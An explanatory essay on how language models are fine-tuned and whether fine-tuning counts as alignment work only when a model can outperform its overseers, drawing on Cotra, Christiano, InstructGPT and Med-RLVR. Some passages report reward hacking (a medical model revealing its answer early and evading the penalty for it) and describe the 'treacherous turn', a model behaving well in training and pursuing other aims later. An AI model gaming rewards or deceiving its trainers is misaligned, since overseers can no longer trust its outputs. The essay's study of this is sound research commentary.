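# Does fine-tuning count as alignment work only when the model outperforms its overseers?

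## How models are fine-tuned, and why people dispute what to call it

Fine-tuning is further training that developers give a machine-learning model after a first, much larger round. Developers first train language models, the programs behind chatbots, on an enormous collection of text. They then fine-tune them with a smaller supply of example answers, human ratings or automatic checks, which turns a model that can continue almost any text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Many people who do this work call it alignment, which is also the name of a research field concerned with keeping very capable AI systems safe. Sceptics see most fine-tuning as product development.

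Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed that alignment researchers fine-tune existing models on tasks, such as health advice, where the model could do better than the people training it. One can draw from her essay the stricter criterion that fine-tuning counts as alignment work only if the model can outperform its overseers, the people whose demonstrations, labels or ratings train it. By this criterion, fine-tuning on tasks where people can simply label the correct answers is ordinary capability training, which makes a model better at a task and does nothing else of interest to the field. Whether that is right depends partly on what fine-tuning does to a model and partly on which of two meanings of "alignment" one uses.

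### Base models

A base model is a language model that has been through the first round only. In that round the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that really came next more probable. Over a text $w_1, w_2, \dots$ the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

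where $\pi$ stands for the model's probabilities. Nothing in this formula refers to a user or a request. Grammar, facts and some reasoning all help with prediction, so a good base model has absorbed a great deal of each. But when someone types in a question, the model produces whatever text would plausibly follow that question on a web page, and often that is something other than an answer.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give examples of GPT-3, OpenAI's base model, failing to follow instructions. They asked it in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, and it produced three more requests for stories. They asked what a list in a piece of code was for, and it produced four multiple-choice options and stopped. GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time, so lack of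 ability doesn't fully explain the failure. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3 could also respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by writing similar phrases. Ouyang and colleagues call the objective of predicting the next word "misaligned" because it differs from the objective of following the user's instructions helpfully and safely.

*Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research, used a set of American medical licensing questions for training. For example, one question describes a 23-year-old woman, 22 weeks pregnant, who has had burning on urination for a day but has no fever and no tenderness over the kidneys. The options for the best treatment are ampicillin, ceftriaxone, ciprofloxacin, doxycycline, nitrofurantoin, or none of these, and the answer key gives E, nitrofurantoin. A base model might also write "E", but it might equally well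 write the next question in the exam.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest remedy is to show the model what a good reply looks like. People write answers $y$ to prompts $x$, and training minimises the same kind of loss as before, now counted over the answer only:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

For the pregnant patient, the target could be the single letter E or a doctor's paragraph recommending nitrofurantoin and explaining why. Either way, the update makes that text more probable after that question and, ideally, makes similar text more probable after similar questions. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate its examples, including their errors. If the doctor had written "ciprofloxacin", which doctors generally avoid in pregnancy, the same formula would have raised the probability of that answer just as strongly.

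Ouyang and colleagues began by hiring about 40 contractors and training GPT-3 on demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts. Zhang and colleagues did a much narrower version of this, training a small base model on 10,178 exam questions with only the correct letter as the target. Their model learned to output a letter with no reasoning before it.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Writing good answers is slow. Telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF exploits this difference. It starts from a model that has had supervised fine-tuning and adds two stages.

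The first stage collects comparisons. Suppose a user describes the patient's symptoms and asks for advice, with no options listed. The model writes two replies, one recommending nitrofurantoin and the other ciprofloxacin, and a labeler picks the better. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score $r(x,y)$ such that score differences predict the labelers' choices. The link between scores and choices is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

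$$\Pr(\text{labeler prefers } a \text{ to } b) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two replies, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When the labeler prefers $a$, the loss for that comparison is $-\log \sigma(r(x,a) - r(x,b))$, which depends on the labeler's choice but not on which reply is correct. If the reward model scores the nitrofurantoin reply 2 and the ciprofloxacin reply 0, it predicts with probability 0.88 that the labeler will choose nitrofurantoin. When the labeler does, the loss is 0.13. When the labeler doesn't know which drugs are safe in pregnancy and chooses the more confident ciprofloxacin reply, the loss is 2.13, and training moves the scores towards the labeler's mistake.

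Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine replies at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and averaged the loss over all pairs. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers generally told them to skip items that required expertise they lacked. Lambert cautions that the "chosen" reply is only better than the alternatives shown, and that every reply in a comparison may be wrong.

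In the second stage the reward model stands in for the labelers. The language model writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} \right],$$

an average over prompts and over the model's own replies. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{start}}$. If training has made some reply ten times as probable as it was at the start, the penalty for that reply is $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$, so the reply must earn at least that much extra reward to be worth it. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an imitation of the labelers, reliable for text like the text they rated. Cotra mentions an earlier experiment on summarising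 Reddit posts in which heavy optimisation against the reward model gave repetitive and sometimes offensive summaries.

Labelers preferred the outputs of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons at equal size. They preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where a reply should contain only information from the prompt, the rate of invented facts fell from 41% to 21%. A separate group of labelers who had produced no training data showed similar preferences, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of the labelers who trained it. Still, the preference figures measure which answers labelers like, and labelers may like an answer that recommends the wrong antibiotic for a pregnant patient.

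The labelers can also be AI models. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a fully public training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used GPT-4o to rate replies for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. Lambert writes in his textbook that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI ratings for the latest commercial models.

### Verifiable rewards

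For some tasks a program can do the scoring. Code either passes its tests or fails them, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof. *Tülu 3* introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training that keeps the RLHF objective and puts a checking function in the reward model's place. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the objective as a loss,

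$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{verify}(y, y^*)\big] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big],$$

where $y^*$ is the reference answer and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of the same log-ratio penalty as above.

The exam question fits this scheme because it has an answer key. Zhang and colleagues had the model write out some reasoning and then a letter, without giving it any examples of medical reasoning. Their program gave −1 to a reply in the wrong format, 0 to a wrong letter and 1 to the correct letter, E. On new questions from the same exam, the model did about as well as a supervised model fine-tuned on letters alone. On 818 health questions from a different test, it scored about 8 percentage points higher. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the supervised model relied on shortcuts. They may be right, but only the model trained with rewards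 could reason before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

A checker that looks only at the final answer gives full reward to a correct letter even when the reasoning before it is false. With six options, a blind guess at the pregnant patient's treatment earns that reward one time in six. During training, the model began to state its answer at the start of the "reasoning" and justify it afterwards. When Zhang and colleagues penalised this, the model began using other wordings that gave the answer away early. Checkers also make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats rejected right answers and accepted wrong ones as two separate error rates and corrects the training for them. Doing without a learned reward model therefore removes one source of error but leaves others.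 Whether training on a task counts as mere capability training because its answers can be checked is a separate question.

### Two senses of "alignment"

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants, a definition many researchers have since used. It concerns motives and explicitly leaves out knowledge and ability. An assistant who buys you apples because they mistakenly think you like them is aligned with you. By the same reasoning, a model that recommends ciprofloxacin to the pregnant patient while sincerely trying to help is aligned but mistaken. Teaching it the right drug makes it a better assistant without making it more aligned in Christiano's sense.

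This definition splits fine-tuning in two. Training a model to answer the patient instead of continuing the exam paper looks like alignment, while teaching it which antibiotics are safe in pregnancy looks like adding knowledge. A single set of training examples can do both, and the loss function doesn't distinguish between them. The definition is also hard to apply to a language model. Christiano called it "extremely imprecise" and warned against inferring a system's motives from the objective that shaped it, since evolution optimised humans for reproduction but humans don't therefore aim to maximise it. He gave the same definition in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research.

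In the other sense, alignment is research aimed at making sure that AI systems far more capable than today's will be safe, including systems whose work people can no longer check. Some researchers used the word for this whole technical problem before Christiano narrowed its meaning. A training run can improve alignment in the first sense, which is a relation between a model and its operator, but it matters to alignment in the second sense only for what people learn from it or can later build on it.

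A project can easily do one without the other. Suppose a clinic takes a base model, has its doctors write five thousand replies to patients' questions, and runs standard supervised fine-tuning. The model used to respond to a patient's question with more questions, and now it answers. As far as Christiano's definition applies to such a system, the clinic has aligned it better. But the clinic has contributed nothing to the safety of far more capable systems, because its doctors could check every reply, the method was years old, and nobody found out how to supervise a model that knows more medicine than the doctors do. Conversely, if people without medical training try to train a model to give medical advice and fail, they end up with a poor assistant, but researchers may learn where supervision fails.

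InstructGPT is a harder case. Ouyang and colleagues concede that their work does not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems, but they defend it as alignment research because several proposals for aligning such systems rely on RLHF and because work on real models shows quickly which techniques succeed. They found, for instance, that the habit of following instructions carried over to French and to code, although both made up a tiny part of the training data. This defence seems strong for the first large run of its type but much weaker for the hundredth, when a team repeats a known recipe for new customers. In a footnote, they distinguish their work from ordinary commercial fine-tuning by its purpose, which is to advance the alignment of general-purpose models rather than to get good performance on a company's own use case, although OpenAI had both purposes.

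### What depends on the label

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT was the first application of the company's alignment research to its product, and that the new models were now the default for paying customers. The release was therefore both a safety result and a commercial upgrade. Calling this work alignment research is fair under Christiano's definition, but a reader who takes the term to mean preparation for far more capable systems will credit the company with more than Ouyang and colleagues claimed.

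The word "alignment" also affects where money goes. Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, and she opened her essay with a notice that the organisation was very uncertain whether to prioritise such projects and was not seeking applications for them. Such a funder needs a way to tell alignment projects from product work, or it will pay for fine-tuning that companies would have paid for themselves. The label can also shift budgets inside a laboratory. Ouyang and colleagues compared the 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work) that their largest RLHF run took with the 3,640 that GPT-3's original training took, and concluded that investing more in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought.

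In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies his textbook, Lambert says that RLHF was meant to align models with human preferences but is now used to make them effective. He adds that outsiders cannot check whether a company's trained model reflects the instructions the company gave its raters. The public therefore has little besides the name to go on when a laboratory counts such training as safety work.

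## The 2021 proposal and its rules for which projects count

Cotra started from the suspicion that GPT-3 could give better health advice than a sick person would get from strangers on Reddit or Facebook. It had learned from an enormous amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and some prompts produced answers that seemed to draw on that text. By default, though, it didn't give advice that good. Given the pregnant patient's symptoms, it might have produced a forum reply recommending cranberry juice, even if a different prompt would have led it to recommend nitrofurantoin.

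She asked how people who understand less about illness than the model does could get it to give the best health advice it can, and how they could tell whether they had succeeded. Getting the best advice is hard because these people have trouble judging it. A doctor could check the advice about the antibiotic, but someone who would otherwise have asked Reddit mostly can't.

Cotra offered the example as an intuition and reported no measurements of GPT-3's medical knowledge. She calls a model "narrowly superhuman" if, with the right training, it could do better at some task than a large group of people, such as the programmers who answer questions on Stack Overflow or the workers who do small online jobs through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. GPT-3 could therefore be narrowly superhuman at health advice even if every doctor gave better advice. When a reader questioned the term, she agreed that the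 model need not already do better than people, as long as there is good reason to suspect that it could.

### The argument from practice

Cotra valued this problem because she expected a similar one later. Eventually, she argued, people will probably need to supervise AI systems that are more capable than almost everyone at almost everything, or else find good reasons to trust them. Nobody could work on such a system in 2021, but researchers could already take a model that seemed to know more about some subject than a particular group of people and try to get that group to train it well. She wanted alignment research to work more like engineering, where people learn a great deal by building prototypes.

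She expected researchers to learn practical things, such as how to choose and train the people who give feedback, what to ask them, and how to combine their answers. They could also try out proposals that had so far existed only on paper. She expected society to have more helpful AI assistants as more powerful systems arrived. Any serious problems would turn up while models were still too weak to do catastrophic harm and researchers had time to study them.

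Practice on a small problem helps with a big one only if the two are similar enough, and Cotra admitted that they may not be. Many researchers worry most about a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well during training because it recognises that it is being trained, then pursues other aims once it can. Teaching GPT-3 to give medical advice would not obviously prepare anyone for that. Cotra replied that milder forms of treachery would probably appear first, that people with experience of large models would be better placed to notice them, and that much of the danger comes from more mundane failures anyway. The last point seems the strongest, since it doesn't depend on guessing which problems will appear first. Overseers rewarding confident medical errors because they can't recognise them is already a failure worth learning to prevent, whether or not the model has aims of its own.

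Because this argument rests on resemblance, it supports ranking projects by how closely they resemble the later problem, but it doesn't give a cutoff below which a project stops being alignment research.

### A formula for projects

Cotra suggested a recipe for generating projects. A team first picks a fuzzy task, meaning one for which no program or simple rule gives an adequate training signal. There should be some evidence that an existing model could do the task much better than a chosen group of people, if only it had the right signal. The team then has three jobs:

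1. **Reward learning.** Find a procedure by which the chosen people can train the model to do the task better than they could do it themselves, and ideally better than they could recognise without help. The procedure must not lean on the researchers' own knowledge of the subject in a way that would fail elsewhere.
2. **Scalability and competitiveness.** Argue or demonstrate that the human work would not have to grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times larger, or if each piece of work took 10 or 100 times longer to demonstrate or evaluate.
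3. **Interpretability and robustness.** Try to understand how the trained model behaves, and remove faults such as lying.

For health advice, the chosen people might be Reddit users with no medical training. The researchers could teach these users general habits, such as splitting a question into parts or asking a second model to find and summarise relevant papers. They would not be allowed to give the users a list of antibiotics that are safe in pregnancy. The users might train an excellent model with that list, but the researchers would learn nothing they could use on a question about tax law.

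The first job contains two standards. Cotra required the model to do a task better than people can, and "ideally" better than they can recognise. A model can often meet the first standard while people can still judge the result, just as most diners can judge a meal they couldn't cook. The second is much harder to arrange, because people's ratings no longer track the quality of the work.

### The four rules

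She then gave rules of thumb for which projects count. They are easier to follow with the reasons attached.

The first rule is that a project should probably fine-tune an existing large model. Cotra had in mind models with far more than a billion parameters, preferably ones that generate text or music. Such a project begins when someone notices that a model has knowledge or skill it isn't using, and larger models are more likely to have unused abilities. Fine-tuning is also far cheaper than training from scratch, so more researchers can afford it.

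The second rule is that making the model larger doesn't count. She wanted to separate making better use of a model's existing abilities from building a more capable model. Training GPT-4, which was still hypothetical when she wrote, therefore wouldn't count, and she added in a footnote that predicting the next token is about as far from a fuzzy training signal as one can get. She argued that a person could do either kind of work without the other, but she didn't think building larger models was always bad.

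Under the third rule, a project probably doesn't count if it uses no human demonstrations or feedback. If a team can reach superhuman performance without them, the task was probably not fuzzy enough. Cotra expected that demonstrations alone would usually fall short too, since a model that only imitates people has no obvious way to surpass them. She thought RLHF would probably be necessary.

She applied this rule to self-driving cars and concluded that they mostly fail it. The companies used large neural networks mainly to recognise objects, and trained them on datasets that contractors had labelled. For the driving itself, she thought simple measurements would probably be enough, such as distance to other cars, position in the lane and smoothness of acceleration. Her treatment of the contractors is close to the criterion. She did not count their labelling as feedback, and a dataset that already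 contains the right answers leaves little doubt about how to train the model.

AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, beats every human player, and Cotra thought it probably makes moves that top players couldn't even reliably recognise as good. She still excluded it because the rules of Go determine who has won, and with enough training that signal can bring out the program's full playing strength. (She allowed that a program trained this way might still acquire aims its designers didn't intend.) So for Cotra, a model's superiority to people matters when human judgement is the only guide to what counts as doing well. The medical exam is like Go, at least as a training task, because a program can compare the model's letter with the answer key's E, however little medicine the researchers know.

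The fourth rule is that the result should be useful. Cotra's examples were advice, research summaries, code, emails, translation and stories. She reasoned that if nobody would value the trained model, aligning it probably wasn't hard enough to be good practice. She didn't ask for a finished product, and she argued that this research would differ from ordinary commercial work.

The clinic whose doctors write five thousand replies to patients comfortably passes three of the rules, because it fine-tunes an existing model, leaves the model's size alone and makes something useful. It does poorly on the rule about human feedback, because its doctors supply demonstrations and could check any answer. It would therefore rank low on Cotra's scale but still count, a distinction that a strict test could not make.

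She wrote that whether a project counts is a matter of degree, and that "the more obvious the training signal is, the less" it counts. Of the four rules, only the one against larger models lacks the word "probably". She also expected some projects that break one or more of the rules to make useful progress on the same problem, though they would be less central examples of the work she proposed.

### Summarising Reddit posts

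Cotra knew of no paper that had done all three parts of her formula. The closest was an experiment by a team Christiano led at OpenAI. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. People who write long posts there often add a short summary labelled "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Summarising is fuzzy in Cotra's sense. Automatic scores existed, but they mostly counted the words a summary shared with a human-written one, and they agreed poorly with people's judgements of quality.

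The researchers kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships. They fine-tuned GPT-3-style models to imitate the posters' own summaries, then collected 64,832 comparisons in which a labeler read a post and chose the better of two summaries. After that, they followed the RLHF procedure that OpenAI later used for InstructGPT.

To measure the results, Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to choose between a model's summary and the one the poster had written:

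| Model | Training | Labelers preferred the model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | imitation of posters' summaries | 43% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | human feedback | 61% |
| 6.7 billion parameters | human feedback | about 65%, after adjusting for length |

Adjusting for length matters because the models had learned to write longer summaries, which cover more of the post. The adjustment lowered their preference rates by roughly 5 percentage points, so length explains some of their advantage over the posters but not most of it. The models also summarised news articles well, though they had never been trained to do so.

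The table's comparison with imitation isn't entirely fair. Collecting the ratings took thousands of hours of labelers' time, while the imitating models learned from summaries that posters had written quickly. A fair test would have spent the same hours on having people write excellent summaries for a model to imitate, but Stiennon and colleagues say they couldn't afford it. Part of the gain may therefore have come from paying for careful human work of any kind. The posters' summaries were also fairly easy to beat. Labelers gave them the top score for overall quality 23% of the time, against 45% for summaries by the larger model trained on feedback.

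Much of the project's effort went into getting good judgments from the labelers. In an earlier experiment, OpenAI's labelers had liked summaries that the researchers considered poor. This time the team trained labelers on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room, had them write down what each summary seemed to mean before seeing the post, and dismissed the least accurate. On one set of comparisons, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73%. On other shared items, using the majority verdict of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

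Cotra credited the experiment with doing the easier version of her first job and a little of the second and third. The models wrote better summaries than the posters, who had supplied the demonstrations, but in her view they did not surpass what the labelers could judge. The agreement figures support her view, since the labelers seem to have judged about as well as the researchers did. The experiment could hardly have shown a model surpassing the labelers' judgment, because their preferences were both the training signal and the measure of success. If a model had written summaries that were better in some way the labelers couldn't see, its score would not have risen.

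She did think the care taken with the labelers was a modest step in the right direction, because it got better judgements from them than a naive use of ratings would have. On the second job, she found no explicit argument that the method would scale, though nothing in it was specific to Reddit. On the third, the team had at least found that training hard against an early version of the reward model eventually made its scores negatively correlated with labelers' preferences, and they used the penalty for drifting to limit this.

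Stiennon and colleagues called this alignment research for their own reasons. They wrote that mistakes in summaries are easy to spot and do little harm, but that the mistakes of more powerful systems will be subtler and more dangerous. They were particularly interested in extending human feedback to tasks where people can't easily evaluate the output. Cotra proposed a next step, now known as sandwiching, in which people who lack some expertise try to train a model as well as experts could. If that proved too ambitious for the models of 2021, she thought it would still be "fairly valuable" to keep doing projects like the Reddit one while watching for chances to go further.

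### Three claims about such projects

People who cite the essay may mean any of three claims. The first is that projects in which a model can outperform its overseers are the most central examples of a certain kind of alignment research. The second is that these projects deserve priority over other work. The third, which is the criterion this report examines, is that no other fine-tuning counts as alignment work.

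The essay plainly makes the first claim. "Central" is Cotra's own word, and the rules exist to pick out the central cases.

It also supports the second, with reservations. Cotra thought her proposal had advantages over three established kinds of research. She considered it more tractable than purely conceptual work and easier for funders to assess, more likely than experiments in small artificial games to carry over to powerful systems, and more focused than mainstream reliability research on models that exceed their overseers. She also thought it could absorb many more people, perhaps a constant 1% or 5% of all activity in machine learning. But she reported that Christiano considered his own conceptual work a better use of his time. Her case for priority was about where additional effort would do the most good, which depends on who is available and what others are already doing.

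The third claim conflicts with what she wrote. She described all three established kinds of research as alignment research and said that she broadly supported them. That doesn't quite refute the criterion, which applies only to fine-tuning, not to mathematics or small games, but her reply to another objection does. She anticipated that some people would prefer to train models never to lie or never to use racist slurs. She answered that this and her own proposal were both "valuable lines of empirical alignment work" and that she wanted more of each. Almost anyone can label a racist slur, so if training a model to avoid slurs is alignment work, fine-tuning can be alignment work even when the overseers know the right answer.

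Cotra came closer to the criterion in a comment under the essay. She wrote that the aim was to find areas where a model's poor performance is mostly due to "misalignment" and not to a lack of "capabilities", though she called both terms fuzzy. This separates projects by the cause of the poor performance rather than by who knows more. For example, GPT-3 responded to a request for a story about a frog with three more requests for stories, probably not because it was unable to write about frogs. The failure looks like misalignment by Cotra's description, but correcting it is capability training by the criterion, because any reader could have seen that the reply was wrong.

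Open Philanthropy's later funding followed the weaker claims. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021), a request for proposals from that October, listed four research directions: measuring and forecasting risks, techniques for enhancing human feedback, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI. The section on human feedback, which Cotra co-wrote, kept several of her rules. Open Philanthropy was especially interested in projects that fine-tune GPT-3 or a similar model, and in projects where raters without the relevant expertise evaluate legal or medical advice, code or answers to physics questions. These were preferences within one of the four directions, and the request listed all four under alignment.

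### The criterion as an argument

The criterion may still be right even though Cotra didn't hold it. It has an obvious attraction for a funder or a sceptical reader, because a scale lets almost any fine-tuning project claim a little credit, and a company could present its whole product line as a modest contribution to safety. There is also a serious line of thought behind it. When people can say which answers are correct, they can simply train on those answers, and the distinctive difficulty of supervising something that knows more than you do never comes up. Set out in full, the argument needs four premises:

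1. Fine-tuning counts as alignment work only if it helps people learn how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their overseers.
2. If a model cannot outperform its overseers at a task, the overseers can reliably label the correct answers.
3. If overseers can reliably label the correct answers, ordinary training on their labels is enough to get the model to do the task as well as it can, so no problem of supervision remains.
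4. Fine-tuning that leaves no problem of supervision to solve makes a model more capable at the task but doesn't help anyone learn how to supervise more capable systems.

Suppose that a model cannot outperform its overseers. By the second premise, they can label its task correctly. By the third, there is then no supervision problem left, so by the fourth, researchers learn nothing from the training about supervising more capable systems. By the first, the training isn't alignment work. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the criterion has to reject at least one premise. As in Cotra's essay, "can outperform" refers to what the model could do with the right training. The criterion is only a necessary condition, so it leaves open whether a project like AlphaGo Zero should count, where the model is better than its overseers but a program scores the games.

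In the first premise, "alignment" means preparing for systems whose work people can no longer check. Someone who uses Christiano's definition can reject that premise, and then disagrees with the criterion largely over what the word means.

The other three premises are claims about training, so evidence can bear on them. The second looks weakest. People with no medical training could fine-tune a small model that knows even less medicine than they do and is too small to learn much more. The model couldn't outperform them, yet they still couldn't say which antibiotic the pregnant patient should take. A defender could restrict the criterion to tasks that the overseers have mastered, but it would then no longer cover all fine-tuning. The third premise assumes that a model trained on correct labels learns the task its overseers had in mind. Zhang and colleagues suspected that their supervised medical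 model had learned shortcuts instead. Ouyang and colleagues found that training mostly on English requests also made InstructGPT follow requests in French, which counts against the fourth premise. Although their labelers could judge most of the English replies, the result still bears on whether good behaviour carries over from examples that people have checked to ones they haven't.

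## What it means for a model to outperform its overseers

The criterion depends on what "outperform" means, and people can fall short of a model in several ways. A pharmacy assistant reading about the pregnant patient, for example, might never think of nitrofurantoin himself, yet recognise it as the right choice when he sees it beside ciprofloxacin. Or he might choose ciprofloxacin at first and change his mind after ten minutes with a reference book. In both cases, a model that recommends nitrofurantoin does better than he would alone, but he could still help to train it.

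### Four thresholds

It helps to separate four comparisons, each of which sets a threshold for the model to pass:

1. Knowledge: under some prompt or training that doesn't itself supply the answers, the model can give correct answers that the overseer couldn't.
2. Demonstration: the model's answers are better than those the overseer would write.
3. Unaided evaluation: the model can produce answers so good that the overseer, working alone, can't reliably tell them from worse ones.
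4. Assisted evaluation: the overseer still can't tell them apart with help, for instance from reference books, colleagues or another model that points out mistakes.

The list runs roughly from easy to hard. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about his earlier work at OpenAI, Leike (2024) used a similar order to describe how people might train an AI system to do alignment research. Training it to imitate human researchers would take it to one level, training it on human judgements of its work would take it further, and giving the human judges AI help would take it further still. But a model needn't pass the thresholds in order. If Cotra was right about GPT-3, it contained more knowledge about illness than Reddit users had but gave worse advice.

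In a comment under her essay, Cotra wrote that nobody had yet published work with a model that could outperform both its trainers' demonstrations and their evaluations. Three years later, Leike thought that people hired to rate chatbots' replies could still usually tell whether the replies were good.

If outperforming overseers means writing better summaries than people do, OpenAI's Reddit summarization model meets the criterion, because labelers preferred its summaries to the posters' own. If it means evaluating summaries better than people do, the model doesn't meet the criterion, and the work counts as capability training even though it was the closest thing Cotra could find to her own proposal. The argument for the criterion needs this stricter reading, because overseers may still be able to label a model's answers when it only writes better than they do.

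### Which people, and which version of the model

Whether a model outperforms its overseers also depends on who they are. A model might give better advice than crowdworkers, about the same as a family doctor, and worse than a specialist in infections during pregnancy. Read literally, the criterion compares the model with whoever supplies the training signal. But then a company could turn capability training into alignment work by replacing its specialists with cheaper labelers. Cotra's proposal also involves weaker overseers, but her researchers would be looking for a procedure that lets those overseers succeed. A company that simply accepts worse labels doesn't learn how to do that. A gap between model and overseer therefore creates an opportunity for alignment work, but isn't enough to make the training count as alignment work.

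Outperforming each overseer is also different from outperforming them as a group. A model may beat each of a hundred doctors but lose to them when they can consult one another, since each knows things that the others don't.

Present performance is easier to measure than potential, but using it as the criterion gives odd results. A base model that is given an exam and continues the text instead of answering does worse than almost anyone, so a project could fail the criterion at the start and meet it by the end. Cotra's notion of potential avoids this problem but can be too easy to satisfy. With enough labels from specialists, a large model could probably learn to beat untrained people at most tasks that depend on knowledge. The comparison is informative about supervision only if the overseers could bring out the model's potential without being given the answers.

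Researchers can estimate a model's potential when better-informed people can check the result. When nobody knows more than the model, a disappointing answer may mean that the model can't do better, or that its overseers haven't found out how to get a better answer from it.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A model can also score higher than every one of its overseers for a rather dull reason. Take a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular drug is safe in pregnancy, and three labelers who each answer 70% of them correctly. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

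$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.$$

Now suppose that on 20% of the questions every labeler holds the same false belief, while on the rest each is right 87.5% of the time, independently. Each labeler still scores $0.8 \times 0.875 = 70\%$, so testing them one at a time wouldn't reveal any difference from the first group. Voting does:

| Labelers voting on each question | All errors independent | Shared false belief on 20% of questions |
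|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 79.9% |
| very many | approaches 100% | approaches 80% |

More votes remove the random error from independent mistakes but not the systematic error from the shared beliefs, so the second group cannot get above 80% however many votes it has.

A model trained on the labels can do this averaging without anyone holding a vote. Supervised fine-tuning loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often labelers give each answer. If seven labelers in eight say "no" to some type of question, a well-trained model gives "no" a probability of 7/8, so its most probable answer is the majority's. One label per question may be enough, provided the model learns to treat similar questions alike. Ordinary training on the second group's labels could bring such a model close to 80%. It would then beat every overseer by 10 percentage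 points while repeating all of their shared mistakes.

A model that knew the truth about every question would be in a worse position. Suppose the researchers have no answer key and score models by how often they agree with a labeler from the second group. A model that is always correct agrees on 70% of questions. A model that is correct on 80% and repeats the shared false beliefs on the rest agrees on $0.8 \times 0.875 + 0.2 = 90\%$. The researchers would choose the less accurate model, and training on these labels would push the better one towards it. (Experiments on misleading answers, which come later, look at what training does in such cases.)

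Labelers seldom all hold the same belief, but the same logic applies to each question separately. Voting improves accuracy on questions a labeler is more likely to get right than wrong, and reduces it on questions a labeler is more likely to get wrong. If each labeler has a 40% chance of getting a question right, a majority vote of three gets it right 35% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven only 25%.

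In the Reddit experiment, taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If agreement measured accuracy and all errors were independent, it should have risen to 81%. Shared mistakes may explain some of the shortfall, but some pairs of summaries were probably harder to tell apart than others, and the researchers' own judgments were noisy.

The criterion should therefore refer to systematic error. Fine-tuning counts as alignment work only if the model could be right where its overseers tend to make the same mistake, so that adding overseers wouldn't help. This excludes the model that only averages out its labelers' random errors. It also makes one premise of the argument easier to defend, because if overseers make no systematic errors at a task, enough of them can label nearly every answer correctly by voting. The revision doesn't help with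 the small model that knows even less medicine than its untrained overseers, since that model can't correct their systematic errors.

### Physicians and medical models

The best models passed the knowledge threshold for most people on exam questions some time ago. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* quotes Ethan Goh of Stanford, who wrote in 2025 that models were scoring close to 100% on multiple-choice tests, many of which come from doctors' exams. HealthBench, which OpenAI released that year, instead tests how models reply in 5,000 conversations about health. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians, who wrote 48,562 criteria for good replies, each specific to a conversation. If the patient is pregnant, one criterion might give points for recommending a drug that is safe in pregnancy and another for asking about allergies. A language model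 grades which criteria a reply meets. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, its grades matched those of physicians about as often as physicians' grades matched each other.

OpenAI also compared the models with physicians, some of whom wrote replies from scratch while others edited a model's reply. Editing is a closer test of the evaluation threshold than writing, because an editor has to notice what is wrong. The Decoder reports that with models from September 2024, edited replies scored higher than the models' own, and physicians writing unaided scored lowest. Those models had therefore passed the demonstration threshold while physicians could still see what to fix. By April 2025, the newest models outscored physicians without any editing. That suggests physicians had less to add, but OpenAI conceded that doctors don't normally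 write chat-style replies to medical questions, so the test may favour the models.

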